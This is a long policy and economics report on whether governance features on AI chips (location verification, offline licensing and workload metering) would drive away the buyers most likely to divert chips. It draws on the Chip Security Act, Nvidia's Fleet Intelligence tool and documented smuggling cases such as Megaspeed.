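# Adverse selection of buyers away from AI chips with governance features

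## AI chips with governance features and the buyers who may avoid them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the huge numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that machine learning requires. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, including the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation. Data centres house them by the thousand. Developers use them to train AI models and then to run those models for customers.

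A governance feature is a function on or attached to an AI chip that lets someone other than its user check or limit where or how the user runs it. A chip is governed if such a feature is active and ungoverned otherwise. Nvidia has begun to require location checks of some customers, and members of the US Congress want to make checks compulsory for exported chips. Some buyers will accept or even welcome this, while others will look for different hardware or rent computing power that comes without the feature. Buyers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid governed chips, so these chips could end up mostly with users who didn't need to be checked.

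The largest buyers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use some of their chips themselves and rent out the rest. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips in their data centres. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need very large clusters, which they both buy and rent. Governments buy chips for national computing centres and for military and intelligence work, and banks, drug companies and universities buy in smaller numbers. Because renting is common, a chip's owner often doesn't decide what runs on it, so checking the owner may reveal little about the user.

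### Why governments want checks after sale

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, especially to China. An export licence specifies the permitted destination and user before a chip ships, but the chip can be moved afterwards. Moving it to an unauthorised destination or user is called diversion.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route for smuggling chips into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, has too few resources to trace many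 of these shipments through several countries.

Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document for compulsory checks, estimates that about 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also reports smuggling to Russia. Nobody now seriously disputes that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

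Most proposed governance features are of three kinds. Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing signals between it and trusted servers. Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid signed licence, which the operator can load without an internet connection. Workload metering records how much or what kind of computation a chip does, so that an outside party can check it.

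### Adverse selection in used cars, insurance and chips

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a market knows something the other side does not, and the terms offered drive away the participants the other side wanted. The standard account is the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". An owner knows whether the car is good, but buyers know only the average quality of cars, so they will pay only for an average one. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

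Akerlof showed with a small model that adverse selection can destroy a market. Suppose that car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at *x*, and that a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all the cars should change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have quality *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every owner will sell, but the average quality is still only 1 and a buyer values the average car at 1.5, so no car is sold at any price.

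In insurance, the buyer knows something the insurer doesn't. People who expect to fall ill want health insurance most, and if the insurer charges everyone a premium based on average health, the healthiest find it a bad deal and drop out. The insurer's cost per customer then rises, so it raises the premium, and the next healthiest leave.

Like buyers of insurance, buyers of AI chips know their own intentions, while the chipmaker and the regulator do not. But a governance feature repels the buyers it was built to catch, whereas insurance attracts the people most likely to claim. This makes the problem harder to notice. An insurer left with bad risks finds out when they file claims, but a regulator receives clean reports from the buyers who remain, whether the feature has deterred misuse or only moved it elsewhere.

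A closer comparison is a car insurer that offers a discount to drivers who accept a speed recorder. Careful drivers tend to accept and reckless ones tend to refuse, but the insurer knows who refused and can charge them more. A chip regulator often doesn't know who avoided the chips with governance features, because a company that bought from another supplier or rented capacity abroad may never appear in its records.

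### When a buyer leaves

Whether a given buyer leaves depends on two sums. Aversion is the most the buyer would pay to avoid a governance feature, and it is negative if the buyer wants the feature. Exit cost is everything the buyer gives up by avoiding governed chips, including price, performance, delay and legal risk. The buyer leaves when aversion exceeds exit cost:

*aversion > exit cost*

Two hypothetical buyers each want 1,000 chips at $40,000 apiece. The first is a trading company in Malaysia that holds a US export authorisation for that country and plans to resell the chips in China. The relevant rule is US export control, and the risky use, meaning the use that the rule exists to detect or prevent, is diversion. The company expects to make an extra $15,000 on each chip it resells, and it believes that location verification would expose the scheme and eliminate that gain. Its aversion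 is therefore about $15,000 a chip. It can buy ungoverned chips through a reseller, but the higher price, some months of delay and added legal risk come to $9,000 a chip. It buys the ungoverned chips and is $6 million better off than if it had given up the scheme. A buyer that wants to avoid a feature because it would expose or block a forbidden use is an evader.

The second buyer is a German insurer that will run the chips in Frankfurt to process claims and has nothing to conceal. It expects to spend some staff time on the checks and worries a little that location data might leak. Together, these concerns give it an aversion of $300 a chip. It faces the same exit cost of $9,000 a chip, so it stays, because leaving would cost it $8.7 million more than it would gain.

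The two buyers choose differently only because the exit cost is higher than one buyer's aversion and lower than the other's. At an exit cost of $20,000, both would stay, and the trading company would have to drop its plan or try to defeat the check. At $200, the chipmaker would lose both customers and could infer nothing about either one's intent from its departure. Selection is strongest in the middle range, where the exit cost is high enough to keep ordinary buyers but low enough that buyers with a great deal at stake still leave.

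A buyer's aversion to a governance feature also doesn't show whether the buyer intends to break the rules. An honest defence ministry that fears a foreign power could switch off its computers may be more averse than any smuggler. An evader who is confident of fooling a check has little reason to pay to avoid it, so if a feature is easy to defeat, evaders can keep buying chips that have it and go undetected.

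Most of the public dispute over chip tracking has been about how many buyers would leave. Transformer reported opponents' argument that compulsory surveillance features could drive buyers around the world away from American technology and make Chinese suppliers such as Huawei more attractive, though in 2025 Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. The concern has some basis. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia representatives over American location-tracking efforts and over alleged security risks in the company's H20 chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that verification would expand exports, because without it Washington has to restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is a risk. If that is right, a lawful buyer in such a region may prefer chips with the feature, because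 it could not get them otherwise.

Both arguments are about the volume of trade and don't establish which buyers would leave. Those who leave could be too few to affect sales and still include most of the evaders.

### What is law and what is proposed

As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not required any of the three features. The proposal closest to becoming law was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced in May 2025. A bipartisan group of House members introduced a companion bill.

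PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the main duties in the Senate bill. Covered chips would need location verification before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if a chip turned up in the wrong place or if someone had diverted or tampered with it. Commerce and the Defense Department would also study further mechanisms, including workload verification, which checks how a chip is being used, and Commerce could later add them to the requirements.

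The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the looser version's provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman claims no legal training, but the quoted text makes the differences clear.

| | Version of May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips begin | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
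| Form of the check | Location verification | Commerce chooses among several mechanisms, including on-site audits |
| Reporting rule due | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of further mechanisms due | After one year | After two years |
| Adding those mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require them if appropriate | Commerce "may" require them |

If the committee's timetable became law in December 2026, the first checks could start as late as December 2027 and any additional mechanisms as late as the end of 2030.

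The change in how chips are checked may matter more to buyers than the delays. Besides audits and signal timing, the permitted mechanisms include certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends this option for data centres with no outside network connection. A military laboratory might tolerate a yearly audit but refuse any software that answers signals from outside. A smuggler might well prefer the audit too. Rehman points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits, which leaves time to move incriminating equipment.

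Under the committee's version, companies would have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. An owner could therefore come to the government's attention merely because a chip stopped responding. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a chip's location.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill, under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause means only that the bill itself does not require a kill switch, although the Fund describes it as a ban. It would not stop a chipmaker from building one, so it gives limited comfort to a foreign buyer who fears remote disabling.

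The Act applies to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so it does not cover chips in American data centres. On the committee's wording, it also seems not to cover chips that reach a foreign buyer before the deadline and are not later re-exported or resold. This would give buyers with a high aversion to governance features a reason to buy early.

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate negotiators planned to put the Act into a package of amendments with two other bills, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item from 15 July. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply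 chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections two days later. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which relayed a Politico report. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

The bill's text followed within days. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a draft dated 8 December, with the bill number still blank. A Chinese financial news report published the next day, 中财网's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), says the bill would require companies to track chips strictly to prevent smuggling and would create a licensing regime for remote access to AI chips, already the subject of a November 2026 rule. It also says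 a vote was expected as early as that week. The Chip Security Act remains a proposal until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, and the committee's version is only a guide to what the final duties might be.

On 30 November, without waiting for Congress to vote, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits. For those buyers, accepting chips with governance features is becoming a condition of doing business with Nvidia, whatever Congress decides.

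Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, cosponsors the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reported in November that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. Before the Act was introduced, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from booting up. The Act adopted only the tracking proposal.

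Foster also said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking the Act calls for. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the same mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to requests for comment.

Smugglers today risk exposure. If AI chips needed a licence to operate, smugglers would instead risk owning hardware that does not work, and would pay more to avoid that risk. So would law-abiding foreign buyers who doubt that Washington will always renew the licence.

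## What location verification, offline licensing and workload metering ask of a buyer

How much a buyer would pay to avoid a governance feature depends on what the feature reveals, who gets that information and whether anyone can use the feature to stop the chip. Location verification reveals the least, and Nvidia has started to require it. Offline licensing gives an outsider the most control but is still mainly a proposal. Nobody has built workload metering as researchers describe it, though Nvidia's location tool already collects some of the same data.

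### Location verification

The method most researchers favour for verifying location measures how long a chip takes to answer a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

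Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds the signal has to go out and come back, so the distance *d* to the chip obeys

*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 km

A 5 ms round trip puts the chip within 500 km of the server. Suppose a chip authorised for Kuala Lumpur responds in 5 ms to a server in Singapore, some 300 km away. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take 26 ms even over a perfectly straight cable. It could still be in Indonesia. Timing the chip from servers in other cities draws a circle around each server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

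Real cables bend and routers add delay, so the chip is usually much closer to the server than the bound suggests. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. GPS lacks this protection. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, GPS signals often can't get through data-centre walls, and an attacker can fake them. Signal timing depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from a permitted place on behalf of a chip somewhere else.

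A timing check alone shows whoever runs the servers which chip responded, roughly where it is and that it is switched on. It doesn't read the customer's data and can't turn anything off. A check can fail for many reasons: someone may have moved the chip, a firewall may have blocked the message, or the machine may be under repair. Chips in crates can't respond, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that timing gives limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. Smugglers who relabel chips and send them on from Malaysia do so at that stage, and the shell company may have gone by the time an expected reply fails to arrive.

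The fullest assessment of the options is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained the method to Tavenner in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and electronic geolocation, and required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. CSET would still use inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

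CSET concludes that location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also finds serious shortcomings in the approach that it thinks have had too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that the exact amount is "unknowable".

Location verification costs little compared with the chips themselves. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later reported an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 a chip each year, compared with the $40,000 chip price in the earlier example. Inspections and staff time would add to this,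 but cost is unlikely to be the reason a buyer objects to location checks.

The accuracy of location verification limits both what the regulator learns and what the buyer reveals. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a report in Tech Times, gives CSET's estimate of that accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres, or Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait.

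The larger limit of location verification is that it doesn't show who is using a chip. A GPU can sit in an authorised Malaysian data centre and pass every check while a customer in China rents it over the internet for its whole working life. Both CSET and opponents of tracking make this point. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context, and that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. CSET's findings cast doubt on the claim about feasibility, at least for periodic checks, but not on the claim about context.

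CSET also says that one body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This might reassure a buyer who distrusts Nvidia, but it would be less reassuring to one who distrusts the US government.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for keeping large numbers of chips running well. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, relaying a Reuters report, described a function that infers a chip's country from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

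Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is roughly 1.4% of the 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped through October 2025, by its own count as cited by the research group Epoch AI. The share is smaller if later shipments are included. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, far more than Fleet Intelligence covered.

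The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that house the GPUs. The agent sends telemetry (data about the chips' location, condition or use) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In its technical introduction to the tool, Nvidia says the agent is read-only and can't change a machine's settings. Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can check this.

The agent also carries out attestation, a cryptographic check of a chip's identity and condition, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It collects measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs using a certificate on the device. The agent then sends the result to an Nvidia server, which compares it with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. The agent can also monitor Hopper chips, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release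 notes list support for the A100 and L40, but it gets no signed evidence from any of these chips.

According to the release notes, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature since version 1.5. The signature, which is easy to confuse with attestation, shows that the report came from Nvidia and hasn't been altered. It can't show that the underlying readings were true, and for an H100 those readings come from software on a computer that the owner controls.

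The agent collects far more than a location check needs. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, it records each machine's name, its public and private internet addresses, its software versions and the serial numbers of its GPUs and disks. It also takes repeated readings of power, temperature, memory use, traffic between GPUs and the activity of each type of arithmetic unit. The list includes no customer files or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but some of the readings give some indication of the kind of work being done. Nvidia's notes link one type of activity to running compressed models, another to training and running models at ordinary precision, and a third to scientific computing. A neocloud that installs the agent to prove its chips' location therefore also gives Nvidia a record of how heavily its customers use them.

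Nvidia has published less about how the tool establishes location. The release notes, through version 1.6, don't mention a location check. Internet addresses give a rough position, but CSET found that methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it uses fall short on security. If an audit relies on addresses instead of timing, it is less likely to catch a determined evader.

Fleet Intelligence can't switch a chip off. When Nvidia first described the tool, it said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It hasn't said what happens if a neocloud refuses to install the agent, although it could presumably stop selling to it. Voltgrid News notes that the November announcement also gave no start date or list of covered chips, and left open whether BIS will receive data outside audits. A buyer deciding now has to guess at all of this. In his written testimony to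 the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described the tool as helping to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that International Computer Concepts, an Illinois seller with a hub in Malaysia, described new US licensing rules for the region as a hurdle for honest customers. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which is free, if it would help those customers get approval for GPUs. If it did, buyers would prefer having the tool to going without it.

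### Offline licensing

Offline licensing lets a regulator stop a chip from working as well as learn about it. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), along with a "fixed set" mechanism that would let chips exchange data at high speed only within a preset group, so that a buyer could not join thousands of them into one training cluster. They were looking for limits that might justify exempting a chip from export controls. A foreign buyer could then be choosing between a restricted chip and no chip.

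James Petrie showed in a 2024 paper how offline licensing could work on existing hardware through an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. In outline, a licensing cycle runs as follows:

1. The chip produces a request containing its identity and a number that it will use only once.
2. The owner passes the request to the regulator, on a memory stick if the data centre has no outside connection.
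3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that one chip, with an allowance of running time or computation.
4. The owner loads the licence, and the firmware checks that the signature is genuine and the licence unused.
5. The chip runs until it has spent the allowance, then slows down or stops until the owner loads another licence.

Petrie's version needs a chip that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, refuses to go back to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and has protected memory that survives a loss of power. He concluded from public documents that the H100 appeared to have all three security features, and that existing chips of this kind might support licensing within a year. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only system, but thought they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

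The regulator learns which chips owners request licences for and, if each licence covers a set number of operations, how heavily the chips are used, but not what the computing is for. For example, a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would use up a licence for 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed, or in 45 days at 80%. An owner who does twice as much computing therefore has to renew twice as often.

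Offline licensing also does not reveal where the chip is. A shell company could obtain a licence in Malaysia and load it onto a chip in China. But when the licence's allowance ran out, the smuggler would have to go back to the regulator, which would be difficult if the shell company had disappeared. The regulator could also demand a location check before each renewal. Short licences therefore make diversion harder, but they also make every honest buyer depend more often on the regulator's goodwill and efficiency.

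A chip stops when its licence lapses, whatever the reason. The regulator may have refused renewal because of a diplomatic dispute, or it may have a backlog. A firmware fault would have the same effect. If an operator rents out 10,000 chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, every idle day costs it $480,000. Licensing could also fail in the opposite way, because someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone.

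As far as public documents show, no chipmaker sells an AI chip that needs a government's licence to keep running. In 2025 Petrie proposed a sturdier design that would spread thousands of independent licence-checking circuits across each chip, but it remains a proposal. Data-centre operators are already familiar with commercial licensing. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which shares a GPU among several users, reduces performance if it can't find a valid licence, and Intel has sold licences that switch on dormant functions in its server processors. These vendors want payment, so they have every reason to renew a licence, whereas a government might have reasons to refuse.

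### Workload metering

Metering can mean anything from keeping a running total to reconstructing how a developer trained a model. The simplest meter counts operations. Suppose 10,000 chips of the kind just described run at 40% of full speed for 90 days. Together they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk when a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A meter could record that total from 10,000 chips training one model or from 10,000 customers with one chip each. To tell the two cases apart, it also has to record which chips exchanged data with each other, and that record starts to show how a developer organises its cluster.

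Metering can also help indicate whether chips are training a model or serving customers. A large training run tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, with heavy, regular traffic between them, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. These patterns are not proof, and a developer could try to disguise them.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a much more demanding system. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep enough information about every training run to prove how they produced those weights. An inspector would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer to account for them and repeat parts of the training to test the account. Governments would also track chip supply so that nobody could build up a hidden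 stock.

The sample can be small. If a forbidden run used a fraction *f* of the chips, and each of them saved a fingerprint, the chance that *n* chips picked at random all missed the run is about

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 10%, checking 44 chips cuts that chance to 1%. The calculation covers only chips on the inspector's list, so if the developer did the forbidden training on unlisted chips, checking every listed chip would find nothing. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on supply-chain tracking as much as on the meter. Evaders who switch to ungoverned chips weaken the scheme, and checking more listed chips cannot fix this.

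A fingerprint doesn't disclose the weights, but repeating part of a training run requires the developer's data and code. Shavit suggested doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, and the developer would have to be confident that nothing leaked from it. The meter doesn't switch anything off, but if a record is missing or doesn't match, the developer has to explain why. Even an honest developer could struggle to do so, because the same training code can give slightly different results on different runs.

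Later work has concentrated on making such checks secure and private, and much of that remains undone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and for safeguards against leaks of chip owners' intellectual property. It also says the mechanisms must work with many different chips and network layouts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered both functions built into the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them, and found that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A wary buyer might prefer a separate device because it is easier to examine than circuits inside a processor.

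Fleet Intelligence already measures how busy a GPU is, which arithmetic units it uses and how much data it exchanges with neighbouring GPUs. Nvidia says most of these readings are for maintenance or performance, and the tool doesn't produce the tamper-resistant record that a regulator would want. But a buyer may judge it by what it could become, particularly since the Senate's Chip Security Act would have officials study whether to require workload verification later.

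### Which feature each buyer would pay most to avoid

The table ranks the three features for each type of buyer, from most to least expected aversion. It assumes that location checks use only timing, that the US government issues the licences and that metering goes beyond a simple count. The ranking is an inference from how the features work. Nobody has published prices or a survey that would measure these aversions directly.

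| Buyer | Greatest aversion | Second | Least | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller planning to divert chips to China | Licensing | Location | Metering | Without renewals the goods stop working, while a location check only exposes the scheme. The reseller cares little about what the final user runs. |
| Developer hiding a training run that breaks a rule on large models | Metering | Licensing | Location | Metering looks for the forbidden run itself. The data centre may be exactly where it should be. |
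| Foreign defence ministry | Licensing | Metering | Location | A foreign power could stop its computers. Metering could reveal the pace of secret work. |
| Leading AI developer that follows the rules | Metering | Licensing | Location | Training methods are valuable secrets. A lapsed licence could interrupt an expensive run, but the sites are often public knowledge. |
| Neocloud outside the United States | Licensing | Metering | Location | A lapse would break contracts with customers, and metering could drive some away. Location checks may help it obtain chips. |
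| Bank, insurer or university | Licensing | Metering | Location | All three aversions are probably small. An interruption would do the most harm. |

Of the three features, location verification is the one each buyer objects to least, except the reseller, who objects to it second most. If that is right, it is the feature most likely to drive away buyers who plan to divert chips without driving away many others. Fleet Intelligence might not have this advantage, because its telemetry makes it more like workload metering, so the neocloud, defence ministry and AI developer may object to it more.

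The defence ministry's row is the least certain. Beijing has already objected to American location tracking, and a military that keeps its computing sites secret could mind revealing their location to within a 20-mile circle more than sharing a usage record. The reseller's row would change if licences lasted for years, since a smuggler could then sell the chips long before they stopped working.

Prices would be the best test of this ranking. If otherwise identical chips sold at a bigger discount with location checks than with licences, the ranking would be wrong for those buyers. Nvidia's new requirement may produce the first useful evidence if neoclouds that decline Fleet Intelligence say whether they object to the location check or to the rest of the data, and if those that accept it gain or lose customers.

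## Buyers who want to evade export controls or oversight

Nearly all the evaders in court records and investigative reporting are trying to get AI chips into China. Some are dealers who divert chips for profit, and others are the Chinese companies and institutes that use them. Supporters of workload metering also worry about developers who might hide a training run from a regulator, but no developer is publicly known to have done so.

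### Dealers and the users they supply

The largest criminal case so far concerns servers, the computers that house AI chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two colleagues with conspiring to break export controls (Kozlowskyj, *AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Reports usually put the case at $2.5 billion, the value of the servers that allegedly went to a front company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment expressly traces only $510 million worth to China, although it alleges that most of the front company's orders ended up there.

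In a separate case that month, US authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November that a Chinese national faced charges over another 917 servers.

Less is known about the users. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and some were on US blacklists, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). C4ADS also used trade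 data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These sums are much smaller than those in the Supermicro case, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its findings are better evidence of who some of the buyers are than of how much they buy.

Dealers and users would dislike different features. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so the person at risk of prosecution is usually a dealer elsewhere. If a chip reported its position from Shenzhen, investigators could trace the dealer who imported it into Malaysia, but they couldn't seize it from the university using it. The university might therefore care much less about location verification than about a licence that could expire.

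Chips also go to countries other than China. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that terrorists and criminal groups might seek AI chips too. Neither this nor a hidden training run has been documented. But the rules a hidden run would break are new or still proposals, and nobody has built a meter that would expose one, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no developer has tried.

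### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is the most disputed case. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Some of the other 50,000 are suspected to have gone to China.

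The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. Both departments confirmed it publicly on 16 November 2026.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's statement that inspections by American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia had also said that it investigated and "debunked" the claims. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips reached China. Some may have been in storage or transit when Nvidia did its count.

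Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 did not settle whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang accepted that smuggling happens but said he had not believed Megaspeed was responsible. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to the company because inspectors got the impression that it didn't want them to look at some of the boxes. In his written statement, Huang promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

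Location verification on every chip could have spared Megaspeed much of this if it is innocent, so it would have had reason to want the feature. If it is guilty, it had reason to pay a lot to avoid it. Megaspeed also seems to have kept getting Nvidia chips after Nvidia refused to sell to it. Bloomberg found that it imported another $787 million of them afterwards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

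### How many chips smugglers have moved

In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the figure for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS built a model of the main smuggling routes and ran it many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain input, such as the size of an order. It based the inputs on press reports of smuggling where it could. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listings data patchy and probably unreliable.

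Epoch AI published a newer estimate of smuggled computing power in April 2026, measured in H100-equivalents (a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two). Its median estimate for the total smuggled through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for the number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for allegations that might be false and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

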